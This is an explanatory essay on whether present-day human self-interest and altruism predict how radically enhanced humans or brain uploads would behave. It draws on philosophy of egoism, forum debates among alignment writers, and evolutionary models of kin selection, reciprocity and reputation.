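# Whether human self-interest and altruism predict how enhanced humans would behave

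## What is being predicted, and what counts as selfish

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities, and radical enhancement raises them far beyond anything people can do today. Nobody knows how a radically enhanced human would treat everyone else, so people usually guess by extrapolating from how humans behave now. The question matters to writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) because some of them would rather trust the future to an enhanced human than to a machine.

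Suppose a company scans the brain of a bus dispatcher. She is forty, has two children, gives a little to charity and is ordinary in most respects. The company runs the scan on a computer as an upload, a working copy of her brain that thinks and remembers as she did. Engineers extend the upload's memory and reasoning until it can outthink every living person, and it eventually controls more wealth and machinery than any government.

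She might use it to make her own life long and delightful and take no interest in anything else. She might give each of her children a continent. She might end hunger among people she will never meet. Or she might keep all her agreements, but only as long as other people can hurt her.

### Four kinds of motive

A different motive would dominate in each of those futures. *Self-interest* is concern for one's own welfare, status and survival, for their own sake. *Partial concern* is concern for particular others, such as family and friends. *Impartial altruism* is concern for the welfare of strangers for their own sake. *Strategic cooperation* is helping others or keeping rules in order to gain from trade, earn a good reputation or avoid punishment.

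Strategic cooperation differs from the other motives because it is a policy that serves them while other people can respond to how they are treated. It also overlaps with them. The encyclopedia article *Altruism, Ethical* calls helping that comes partly from an expectation of benefits in return "reciprocal altruism", and places it somewhere between self-interest and pure altruism.

Most real acts have more than one motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a driver who slows down where children are playing. She cares about the children, and she also knows that she could be charged with reckless driving if she hit one, so her caution is both altruistic and self-interested. Observing that she slows down is enough for most purposes, but not for predicting what she would do without police or courts, which is roughly the upload's situation.

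Altruism does not always require sacrifice either. An act is altruistic in the strong sense if the person expects to lose by it, and in the weak sense if the good of others is at least part of the reason for it. A sick man who rings the box office so that someone else can use his theatre ticket is altruistic in the weak sense, but he gives up nothing. Someone with the resources of a civilisation could give a great deal of help without losing anything, and so might do enormous good even if they would never make a sacrifice.

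Some motives fit none of the four headings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* lists the desires to take revenge, preserve great works of art, do one's duty and obey God's commandments. None of these is a desire for one's own or anyone else's welfare. They may take up little of an ordinary week, but an upload with a grudge or a religious mission could devote a great deal to it.

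### One parent's budget

Before the scan, the dispatcher might take home $60,000 a year, spend $40,000 on herself, pay $18,000 for her children's schooling and give $2,000 to a charity that treats malaria abroad. (These figures are made up.) The selfish share of her spending is 97% if the school fees count as selfish because the children are hers, and 67% if the fees count as altruistic, even though her behavior is the same in both cases.

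People who argue about human nature define altruism and selfishness differently. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helping someone with whom one has a personal tie is altruistic if the helper wants that person's good for that person's sake. Several participants in the dispute over enhanced humans count helping family and friends as selfish. Biologists define altruism as behaviour that lowers an organism's own reproductive fitness and raises another's, so a mother's care for her children usually does not qualify, however much she loves them.

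The right count depends on the question. The $2,000 she gives to strangers is the relevant figure for predicting how the upload will treat billions of them, and the school fees offer little reassurance. But the school fees may be the best evidence of whether she can want another person's good with no return to herself, and a person with that capacity might conceivably extend it to strangers. It is therefore sensible to keep partial concern separate and report her spending as 67% on herself, 30% on her children and 3% on strangers.

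Even then, the budget shows only where the money went. She may pay the school because she wants her children to do well, because the neighbours would think less of her if she didn't, or because she hopes the children will support her in old age.

### Psychological egoism

Someone may object that the other 33% is selfish too. Psychological egoism is the view that every motive is at bottom self-interested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* states it in terms of ultimate desires, which are for something as an end in itself, as opposed to instrumental desires, which are for a means to something else. An egoist can grant that the dispatcher wants her children to do well, but he holds that she wants it for the sake of something else, such as pride or freedom from guilt.

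A story about Abraham Lincoln has the same structure. While arguing that everyone is self-interested, he supposedly stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion pointed out the contradiction, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them.

The claim that people always act to satisfy their own desires can't predict how an upload would behave. This argument for egoism needs no evidence, because it assumes that whatever a person does, she does because she wants to. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, saw in 1726 that a person's own desires can be about something other than herself. And if "desire" simply means whatever moves someone to act, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, then "we always act on our desires" is a tautology. This kind of egoism fits any possible upload, whether she ends hunger or lets people starve, because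 either way she did what she wanted.

A less empty argument is that people want things only for the satisfaction of getting them, as a hungry person might want only the feeling of having eaten. This doesn't explain parents' behavior well. A father may save money so that his children will prosper long after his death, without knowing whether the plan will succeed. He won't be alive to enjoy the result, and an uncertain hope gives him little satisfaction now.

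Opponents of egoism have not settled the question by reasoning alone either. Butler observed that people get pleasure from a thing only because they already wanted it, so the pleasure of helping presupposes a desire to help. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied that this leaves open where the desire to help came from, since people could want to help as a means to pleasure.

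Egoism, if stated carefully, is an empirical hypothesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single ultimate desire that isn't for the person's own benefit would refute it, and psychologists have tested versions of it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg suspected that egoists would let no conceivable behaviour count against their view, which is a fair criticism of those who state it carelessly.

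Nobody can assume egoism at the outset and still claim to be finding out how selfish people are. Egoism is also the wrong sort of claim for this purpose, because it covers every motive of every person, while the dispute over enhanced humans is about the proportions of selfishness and altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it far more plausible that motives vary a great deal: some people are never altruistic, some are altruistic when it requires no sacrifice, and many will make sacrifices, ranging from small to extraordinary.

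The distinction between ultimate and instrumental desires is still worth keeping because enhancement makes it matter more. If Lincoln saved the piglets only for his peace of mind, then a Lincoln who could edit his own brain could get that peace of mind without saving them. If he ultimately wanted the piglets to live, he would still have to save them to get what he wanted. The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson based experiments on a simpler version of this idea. He gave some people an easy way to walk away from another person's suffering, reasoning that anyone who merely wants to stop feeling bad will take it.

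### What enhancement might change

"Enhancement" covers five changes that could happen separately. The first is greater intelligence, meaning better reasoning, memory and planning. The second is more knowledge and time to reflect. An upload on fast hardware, for example, might spend the equivalent of centuries thinking about what it values without becoming more intelligent. The third is greater wealth. The fourth is more power over others, which depends on how many people can still refuse or punish you. The fifth is a change to the brain's motivational system, the circuits and chemicals that make things feel wanted, feared or loved. Engineers could alter that system on purpose or by accident.

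Wealth and power may have opposite effects on how selfish people are. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt argues for raising human intelligence and expects abundance to leave people more room to care about others. But tsvibt also warns that a small minority with sole access to the technology might start to deviate morally.

The main routes to enhancement affect these things to different degrees. Genetic selection means choosing or building embryos with many of the gene variants associated with high intelligence-test scores. Brain interfaces are electrodes that connect a brain to a computer or another brain, or add connections between distant parts of the same brain. Uploading copies a brain into software, which engineers can then speed up and modify.

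A child born from a selected embryo still has a human brain and a human childhood, whereas engineers have to rebuild an upload's whole mind. tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* rates the risk of distorted values much higher for uploads than for the other methods, partly because the deep brain structures that carry much of what a person values are harder to model than the cortex.

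### The level claim and the transfer claim

Predicting how the dispatcher's upload would behave from the dispatcher herself requires two claims, which people often make together. The *level claim* is about the mix of motives people have now, usually described as mostly self-interest and partial concern with a little impartial altruism. The *transfer claim* is that this mix survives enhancement. If it does, the present mix can serve as a *baseline*, a starting estimate for how enhanced humans would behave.

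Anyone who predicts a selfish upload because people are selfish assumes both that most people are selfish and that an upload would stay that way. Someone could accept the first claim and still expect a kind upload, if long reflection would change the upload's mind. It is also consistent to think that people are kind but fear the upload, because people's kindness depends on others being able to retaliate, or on brain chemistry that the copying loses.

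The transfer claim is about motives, and the same motives can produce different conduct. If the dispatcher wants nothing more for herself after the first few million dollars, she could spend most of a vast fortune on strangers even though her concern for them is still 3%.

The baseline has to include the spread among people as well as the average, because the upload is one person, who may not be typical. To map an animal's brain, researchers currently fix it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and the first humans to volunteer for anything similar are very unlikely to be a random sample. A difference between a group and the general population that results from how people entered the group is called a *selection effect*.

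### Why all the evidence is indirect

No radically enhanced human exists, and the available technology is far from producing one. Nucleus Genomics offers parents predictions about their embryos' intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. The company puts the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos over an average one at about 7 IQ points. Researchers in 2019 had estimated about 3, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). An advertising watchdog has found that the company failed to show it can identify the highest-IQ embryo in a group. tsvibt is aiming for people about 105 points, or seven standard deviations, above the mean. Brain implants provide fewer than ten thousand connections, but tsvibt guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million.

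Uploading has got as far as the fruit fly, and only partly. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded one, and showed a simulated fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fly's brain, with its 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. But *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the 2024 model a Berkeley group built from that map gives every neuron the same firing threshold, because nobody can measure the thresholds cell by cell. The map also doesn't show how connections change with learning, or what a dose of octopamine, a chemical messenger that shifts an insect's arousal and drive, would do. Copying a motive would require some of this missing information.

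Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects a working emulation of a human brain within a few decades but rules it out for the next few years. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They don't address whether an emulation would keep the original's personality, which is the question that matters in the dispatcher's case.

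Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Experiments in which people divide money, and comparisons of generosity between societies, bear mainly on the level claim. Evolutionary and economic theory bear on the transfer claim by explaining which circumstances a motive depends on. The remaining evidence comes from people who have moved a short way along one dimension of enhancement.

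| Change | Who stands in for the enhanced human | Where the likeness is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | People with high test scores | They are all within the present human range |
| Knowledge and time to reflect | Moral philosophers, students of ethics, people who deliberate before choosing | They have had years at most, with ordinary brains |
| Wealth | Rich people, and people who come into money | They still depend on others; the self-made rich are a selected group |
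| Power over others | Rulers, bosses, people whom experimenters put in charge | Rivals, courts or the experimenter can usually still stop them |
| Motivational machinery | People with brain injuries, or under the influence of drugs or hormones | Damage and dosing are crude next to deliberate redesign |

These people mostly show the effects of one change at a time. A lottery winner becomes rich with the same brain she had before, and a brain injury can alter a patient's feelings for his family without also making him rich. The dispatcher's upload would go through all five changes, possibly within a few months, and a change that is harmless by itself might be harmful in combination with the others. For example, greater intelligence may change a person little while she still has to get along with her neighbours, but much more once she no longer needs them.

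## The claim that people are mostly selfish, and the replies

Predictions that uploads would be selfish usually start from what people do with their money. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded an AI company, made this case and defended it against several critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. His argument appears in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a thread of short posts that he opened in 2020, though the argument dates from 2023 and 2024. He disputed the hope that a good future will more or less follow once AI systems reliably do what people want. He expects the result to be mostly higher consumption.

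### From household budgets to aligned AI

Barnett first cites 2019 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which the typical American household spent most of its money on housing, vehicles, utilities and similar things, and 3.1% on gifts and charity. Nearly everything else benefited the household itself or its family and friends. The 3.1% figure isn't a full measure of altruism, and Barnett didn't present it as one. It includes some gifts to relatives, which makes it too high, but leaves out volunteering and voting, which may make it too low.

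People today are many times richer than their ancestors of a few centuries ago. If people became more generous once they were comfortable, Barnett argues, the share of spending that goes to helping others should have risen a lot by now, and he sees little sign that it has. This is the weakest step in his argument. He admits that the historical question is complicated and unsettled, so the step offers only a reason for doubt. A commenter writing as JWS thought that people and countries do, on the whole, get morally better as they get wealthier.

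In the last step, Barnett argues that aligned AI would mainly make people richer, because owning a machine that does whatever you want is a lot like having a large fortune. Customers would also choose AIs that work for them, just as an employer hires someone to work for the firm and not for humanity in general. Barnett concludes that the AIs would serve people's *revealed preferences*, which show in what people buy and do rather than in what they call right. Someone who suspects that eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway has a revealed preference for meat.

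*aligned ai is dual use technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues against expecting abundance to make people generous. It compares this to a peasant in 1023 expecting the French of 2023 to be so rich that nobody outside France would die of a preventable disease. The French did become that rich, but people elsewhere still die of preventable diseases. One commenter objected that the argument extrapolates from a trend seen over one or two orders of magnitude of wealth to perhaps forty.

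Of the five changes that enhancement might bring, Barnett's argument covers only greater wealth. A household budget tells us nothing about the other four.

### Whether love of family is selfish

Barnett says he counts concern for family and friends as selfish. By that definition, the dispatcher is 97% selfish. JWS objected to this and asked whether Barnett was taking a position on psychological egoism.

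His argument doesn't depend on egoism, because he wants to know how strangers, animals and artificial minds will fare, and paying a child's school fees does nothing for any of these. But his label covers both a mother who would ruin herself for her children and a man who would sell his children, and I would not want to make the same forecast for both.

Barnett also ran an informal Twitter poll asking his followers, mostly effective altruists, whether they would admit immigrants from another universe. In early results, they were much more willing to admit humans like us than people who look and act human but care only about their families. He attributed this to bias in favour of humanity. A simpler reading is that the respondents think real people care about more than their families, although a poll can't show that they are right.

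### A tenth of a very large fortune

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in Barnett's thread in February 2024. He broadly accepted that aligned AI would be like giving everyone a fortune, but he doubted that "primarily selfish" described the result well. He suggested that billionaires spend something like 10% of their income on altruism, and guessed that if humans kept control of the future, they would use 10–20% of its resources well.

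Barnett answered that people who are 90% selfish are still primarily selfish. That's true, but Greenblatt was asking what the other 10% would buy. If the upload had $1,000 trillion (an invented figure) and gave away a tenth, that would come to $12,500 for every person alive.

The 10% is a guess. In the comments on *aligned ai is dual use technology*, Barnett cited a Forbes estimate that the 400 richest Americans of 2023 had given away less than 6% of their combined net worth. This doesn't directly contradict Greenblatt, because a share of income is different from a share of accumulated wealth. Barnett also gives little weight to promises to donate after death, since the dead have almost no selfish use for money. Discounting such promises matters more for an upload, because her bequests may never be paid if she never ages.

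Greenblatt agrees that people are more selfish than altruistic, but disputes how bad that would be. His guess of 10% for the altruistic share of billionaires' spending is about three times the share in an ordinary household's budget. If the guess is right, and billionaires aren't just an unusual group of people, then the altruistic share already rises with wealth, and extrapolating from the ordinary budget is too pessimistic.

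### Harm from the other nine tenths

Barnett's better answer was that selfish spending can harm beings who have no money to spend. He doesn't think selfishness is bad in itself, because if everyone is rich, spending money on themselves may be no worse than spending it on each other. But most people eat meat because they would rather not give it up, including many who privately dislike what happens to the animals. The result is a huge factory farming industry and a small amount of charity that tries to reduce the suffering in it. Barnett finds it unclear whether the good done by the charity outweighs the harm done by the farms.

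A little algebra shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *a* be the share of resources that goes to altruism, *g* the good that each altruistic dollar does, and *h* the average harm that each remaining dollar does to others, after subtracting any benefits. The total effect on others is

*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *h*,

which is positive only if *h*/*g* is smaller than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an altruistic share of 10%, the limit is one ninth. Altruism wins if a selfish dollar does less than a ninth as much harm as an altruistic dollar does good. With a 3% share the limit falls to about one thirty-second, and with 20% it rises to a quarter.

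A small altruistic share of spending can be enough, but only if selfish spending is fairly harmless. How much good each altruistic dollar does is also uncertain. Barnett notes that people count environmental conservation as altruism, but he doubts its value because wild animals suffer so much.

Greenblatt expects the harm from selfish consumption to shrink. When a rich man buys a large boat, he wants the boat and the admiration, and neither matters much morally next to the best or worst things he could do with the money. Any serious harm comes from how people make the boat. As production methods change, Greenblatt expects such side effects to matter less and less compared with what people intend. He thinks that with mature technology, the cheapest way to produce meat very likely won't involve any animal suffering.

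I think he is probably right about meat, which makes factory farming weaker evidence about the far future than Barnett suggests. But his argument only covers harm that comes from an outdated way of making something. Barnett had also suggested that AIs that can suffer might be more productive or cheaper to train. In that case the cheapest method would be cruel, and better technology wouldn't replace it.

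People might also want the harmful thing itself. Michael St Jules, another commenter in Barnett's thread, suggested that they may want to use artificial minds for entertainment or out of curiosity. *aligned ai is dual use technology* describes a more extreme scenario, a galaxy where most of the beings who matter morally exist because a few powerful people enjoy their company. Their welfare would depend on what sort of company those people like. Greenblatt's argument gives no reason to expect that these beings would be protected, and an upload who could create minds at will could create a great many of them.

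### Whether society runs on selfishness

Barnett had another argument with Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI alignment and focuses on how the brain works. It began after Carlsmith asked in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) whether humans who pursued their own values to extremes would be as dangerous to one another as a misaligned AI.

Barnett first argued that if the arrival of powerful beings with different values were always bad for you, population growth would be too, because every child grows up to want different things. Yet he doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. His share of power would be ten times greater, but fewer people would mean less trade and fewer inventions.

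Byrnes replied that growth is safe because most people who are born care about others for their own sake. He roughly estimated that 1% are sociopaths, who treat relationships purely as transactions, telling the truth while it benefits them and betraying you when it doesn't. They already do a lot of damage, and he thought a world where 90% of people were like that would be a catastrophe.

Barnett answered with Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the baker's self-interest, not his benevolence. An entirely selfish baker would still sell bread. He would rarely commit fraud, because he could seldom be sure of getting away with it and the penalties are severe. He would tell the truth about most things, because he deals with the same people repeatedly and lies tend to come out. He would also support laws against theft, since thieves might rob him. If altruism disappeared, Barnett suggested,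 charity might fall from 3% of GDP to nothing, but people would still trade and obey the law.

Self-interest explains the baker's behavior much better than it explains that of the police. In later comments about whether law could restrain selfish AIs, Byrnes pointed out that our institutions depend on nearly all judges, tax officials and soldiers with access to weapons being honest. If they were all selfish, someone else would have to enforce the rules against them. A strong enough coalition could also agree to change the rules and take what it wants.

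Byrnes added that most people refrain from theft because they never consider it, not because they judge it too risky. He suspects that anyone who studied undetectable theft for months, as seriously as people study economics, would find ways to profit at negligible risk. He also described someone he knew, a sociopath and pathological liar by his account, who rose from lab technician to head of research at a major university. One case proves little, but it is an example of someone who escaped punishment despite repeated dealings with others.

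I find Byrnes more convincing about institutions, but honest institutions need less kindness than he seems to think. A judge who refuses bribes because taking them would be wrong might still give nothing to strangers. Millions of such people could keep the courts running and still have the household budgets that Barnett describes. Barnett's typical selfish person also loves her children, so she is a poor stand-in for a sociopath. On these points, Byrnes and Barnett are partly describing different things.

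Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive to do what would look good to those they respect, although from the inside it feels like doing the right thing. This isn't quite altruism, and it isn't strategic cooperation either, because it stops people from stealing even when theft would pay. But it can also discourage unusual generosity. Byrnes guesses that a random person in the street would be suspicious of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Someone driven by the approval of people she respects may change a good deal if she comes to respect nobody, as an upload surrounded by much slower minds might.

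### Where the two accounts come apart

Suppose the dispatcher finds $500 on an empty bus and hands it in. Barnett can say that the dispatcher was afraid of losing her job, and Byrnes can say that she never thought of keeping the money, because both explanations fit what she did.

Let *G* be what she would gain by keeping the money, *p* the chance that someone finds out, *L* what she would lose if they did, and *c* the dollar value she places on not wronging someone. A purely selfish person returns the money if *pL* is greater than *G*. Someone with a conscience returns it if *pL* + *c* is greater than *G*. If the chance of discovery is 5% and losing her job would cost her $50,000, then *pL* is $2,500, five times the $500 she found, so she returns it whether or not she has a conscience.

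Much of ordinary life is like this, so ordinary good behavior is weak evidence for either side. The predictions differ only when *p* or *L* is close to zero. Then the selfish person keeps the money, and the other person returns it if *c* is more than $500. Experimenters try to create such situations with small sums.

Enhancement would change every term except *c* in ways that make bad behavior more likely. A much more intelligent upload could quickly find the undetectable crimes that Byrnes thinks people never look for, so *p* would fall. As she became more powerful, fewer people could punish her, so *L* would fall too. *G* could grow from $500 to control of a continent. Unless *c* grew along with the stakes, a real but modest conscience could be too weak to restrain her. The upload might therefore behave badly even if Byrnes is entirely right about ordinary people.

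Byrnes might object that decent people don't weigh the benefits of wronging others, because they don't consider it an option. That protects everyone else only while the upload keeps leaving such options out of her plans, and an engineered mind that plans more thoroughly may consider them. More thorough planning could also help, and a commenter on *aligned ai is dual use technology* expected people to become more altruistic as they became more strategic. The commenter observed that people don't pursue their own interests strategically either. Hardly anyone donates to life-extension research, for example, though they would benefit from it. Another commenter replied that humans have enslaved one another without feeling the guilt they should have felt.

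### What each side expects of an enhanced person

None of these three writers gave a full forecast for someone like the dispatcher's upload. Barnett came closest. Greenblatt made an estimate for humanity as a whole, and the predictions attributed to Byrnes follow from his view of ordinary people.

| View | While others can still punish her | Once nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | She obeys the law, trades, and spends mostly on herself and those close to her | Her good behavior has lost its main support |
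| Greenblatt | She spends mostly on herself, with perhaps a tenth for altruism | The altruistic share still does a lot of good, and side effects shrink |
| Byrnes | She follows norms because they seem right to her | She goes on caring about people, unless she was one of the 1% |

Barnett is quite optimistic about a whole population of enhanced humans, who would have reasons to trade and to obey the law. In April 2024 he wrote that genetically engineered humans would presumably become smarter than everyone else, and better at persuasion and deceit, but that he expected them largely to work within existing institutions. But in October 2023 he had said he would be "pretty worried" if a random human, or a small random group, became gods.

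Siebe Rozendal, another commenter, challenged Barnett to name cases where one person has power over another, faces little risk of punishment, and yet doesn't put the weaker person at high risk of serious harm. The examples Rozendal could think of were all bad: dictators, slaveholders, and husbands in highly patriarchal societies. Barnett asked why anyone should assume a low risk of punishment, since norms and laws would still apply. This is a fair answer for a large population of enhanced people, but not for a single upload more powerful than any government.

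Rozendal's list isn't decisive either. Dictators are not a random sample of humanity, and he left out parents, who have enormous power over their small children and mostly treat them well. But parents love their children, so this is better evidence of concern for people they love than of how anyone would treat strangers.

Byrnes defended people as they behave in the normal world, and didn't claim that his defence covered someone with unlimited power. He accepted that if one person took over the universe and filled the galaxies with whatever she liked, another person might be about as unhappy as if she had filled them with paperclips. The first person could care about people in the ordinary way and still want a universe that most of them would hate.

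## Evolutionary theory: why people help others, and which reasons depend on equal power

Barnett expects people to behave well because they benefit from it, while Byrnes expects most of them to keep doing so even when they don't benefit. Biologists have long tried to solve a similar puzzle, why helpfulness survives when natural selection spreads traits that leave more descendants. An animal that gives up food or safety for another should have fewer offspring than its selfish neighbours. Biologists have several explanations, each describing circumstances in which helping benefited our ancestors. Some of those circumstances would disappear for the dispatcher's upload. Helping may have benefited the helper only because other people were watching, had something the helper needed, or could retaliate.

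### Relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry copies of the same gene. This is *kin selection*. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours the help if

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in expected offspring. The relatedness *r* is one half for a child or full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. Suppose that warning someone about a leopard costs a woman one child on average and gains the other person three. If that person is her brother, *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds the cost, and the tendency to warn brothers spreads. For a cousin *rb* is only 0.375, and it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* describes the quantity that selection increases as *inclusive fitness*, a person's own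 reproductive output plus that of her relatives, weighted by relatedness.

In *Relatedness and altruism*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch expects readers to wonder how such a simple rule could hold for something as messy as natural selection. Martin Nowak and Edward O. Wilson went further and argued that the theory's successes are mostly illusory. They disagree with its defenders about how to model the evolution of helping, but both sides can accept that parents love their children.

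Hamilton's rule doesn't depend on onlookers or retaliation. A newborn can't return its mother's help, ruin her reputation or punish her, yet selection still favours feeding it. The dispatcher's care for her children is therefore the part of her good conduct least likely to weaken if she becomes powerful. But kin selection gives her no reason to care about people outside her family.

### Favours returned

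Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that unrelated animals could evolve to help each other if the favours balanced out over time. This is called *direct reciprocity*. The partners usually have to recognise each other, or a cheat could move on to the next victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism* mentions that animals that meet only one or a few others in their whole lives may not need to recognise each other.

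The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets *R* = 3 points. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets *T* = 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cheat, each gets *P* = 1. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other player does.

Now let them play indefinitely, each cooperating until the other cheats and then cheating forever. The *discount factor* δ is the value today of a point in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for players who are impatient or who doubt that there will be a next round. Permanent cooperation is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* now and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

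δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Cooperating is better for anyone who values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

Suppose one player becomes so strong that she gets 4 points from open conflict. Her threshold is now (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2, and since no discount factor can exceed 1, no degree of patience will make her cooperate. The other player's only threat is open conflict, which doesn't deter her because she would get only 3 points from cooperating. Strictly speaking, this means she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

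Enhancement would weaken cooperation less by making cheats hard to catch than by making them hard to hurt. If the victim notices a cheat with probability *q*, the threshold with the original payoffs becomes 1/(1 + *q*). This is about 0.91 at a one-in-ten chance of detection and about 0.99 at one in a hundred. These thresholds are hard to meet for a person who may die next year, but an upload who expects to live for a million years might meet them easily. A long life can therefore make up for poor detection, but not for a *P* of 4.

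The model doesn't show that an upload's *P* would be 4. Even if she were sure to win a war, she might lose a lot by ruining her trading partners, which would keep *P* below *R*. That potential loss protects people as long as they make things she can't get more cheaply some other way. Once her own machines or copies of herself do all the work, direct reciprocity gives her no reason to keep the peace.

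### Reputation

People also gain from helping someone who will never repay them, if others see them help and treat them better for it. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*. A related idea is *partner choice*. People choose whom to hunt with, marry or trade with, so they benefit from being someone others would choose. If the other hunters can leave a stingy hunter behind, they don't need to punish him.

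According to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride*, our foraging ancestors' survival depended on how much the people around them valued them, since that affected who would help. Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, argues that pride, shame and guilt evolved to deal with this. Pride encourages achievements that others value. Shame limits the damage when discreditable information gets out. Guilt leads people to make amends after they have given too little weight to the welfare of someone valuable to them.

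These reasons for helping others all depend on needing other people, and most also depend on being observed. An upload who can copy herself doesn't need anyone to choose her as a partner. If several uploads had similar power, they would still care about their reputations with one another, but this would help ordinary people only if the uploads judged each other by how they treated the weak. Powerful people have often admired one another without considering this.

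### Groups and punishment

Biologists once often explained helping behavior as good for the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, this changed in the 1960s, when G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection between groups is a weak force. Models seemed to show that such selection has significant effects only under a narrow range of conditions.

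A made-up example shows why the conditions matter. Two groups have 100 people each, and each person would have 10 descendants if there were no altruists. Each altruist gives up one descendant, and everyone gains a number of descendants equal to five times the fraction of altruists in their group.

If the first group has 80 altruists and the second has 20, altruists have fewer descendants than their selfish neighbours in both groups (13 each against 14 in the first, and 10 against 11 in the second). Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to about 52%, because the group with more altruists grows faster. If the groups start with 60 and 40 altruists instead, the overall share falls to about 48%. Altruism spreads only while the groups stay very different, and migration and marriage between groups make them more alike.

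The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis think human groups met the conditions. They argue that people are *strong reciprocators*, who cooperate with cooperators and punish cheats even when they lose by it and expect nothing back. Groups with many such people would have survived wars and famines more often, and sharing food within the group would have kept altruists from having far fewer children than selfish members.

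Critics, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, think generosity towards someone you will never meet again could come from ordinary reciprocity under uncertainty, without any role for groups. Our ancestors could rarely be sure that a meeting was the last. If being kind means giving up 1 unit of benefit and a lasting partnership brings 20, kindness is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of meeting again exceeds 5%. People who were nearly always kind would have done better than people who tried to guess whether they would meet someone again.

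On either account, people help and punish others even when they get nothing in return. But the accounts differ on what happens when someone becomes certain that nobody can repay or punish her. If generosity evolved as insurance against misjudging the situation, the feeling may weaken as she grows more certain, and a superintelligent upload could be very certain.

Strong reciprocity also restrains powerful people through others' willingness to punish them. Foragers can band together against someone who tries to dominate them because no single forager can beat several others together. An upload could ignore such a coalition if she were stronger than any government. She might still be a strong reciprocator, but that would be only partly reassuring, because she would want to punish people who broke her rules and nobody could moderate her punishments.

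| Why helping paid | Did someone have to see it? | Did the helper need others? | Did others have to be able to hurt the helper? | Feelings it may have left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | No | No | No | Love of children and close relatives |
| Direct reciprocity | The partner did | Yes | Yes, if only by withdrawing help | Gratitude, grudges |
| Reputation and partner choice | Yes | Yes | No, losing partners was enough | Pride, shame, guilt |
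| Strong reciprocity | Not for each act | Yes, the group had to survive | Yes, to keep cheats in line | Loyalty to the group, anger at cheats |

### A motive can outlive its function

The last column matters because the reason a feeling evolved can differ from what the person who has it wants. A couple who adopt an unrelated baby gain nothing by Hamilton's rule, because *r*, their genetic relatedness to the child, is about zero, but they may love the child as much as any parents do. Parental love evolved because the babies people raised were usually their own, but the couple want this child to be well. An upload has no genes to pass on, but she could go on loving her children as before.

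Discussing his essay *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* for the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson raised the possibility that concern for strangers is parental nurturance extended beyond one's own children. He conceded that someone still had to work out the details.

In *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, Byrnes argues that people evolved to want approval for its own sake because they plan badly, especially when young. A perfect planner could get the same benefits by fitting in with the group exactly when this helped. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries even though they know the consequences, because knowledge is a weaker motive than pain. Similarly, someone who simply wants to be liked will usually end up with more allies than someone who has to remember why allies are useful, but she will also want to be liked when it gets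 her nothing.

Enhancement would make the upload a much better planner, so this reason for having the drive to be liked would no longer apply. But the drive wouldn't disappear just because the reason it evolved had. She would use her better planning to get what she wants, which includes being liked. She would lose the drive only if someone edited it out, the copying process damaged it, or copies without it multiplied faster.

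Harmful feelings can outlive their function just as easily. Nothing in the theory suggests that spite would fade any sooner than love.

### Byrnes's account of social drives

Byrnes has tried to explain what these motives are in the brain. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes the brain as a learning system with a built-in reward function, which makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and so on for dozens of other things. The circuits responsible are *innate drives*. A *desire* is something the brain learns to treat as good in itself because the thought of it has regularly come just before a reward. If the thought stops predicting reward, the brain unlearns the desire.

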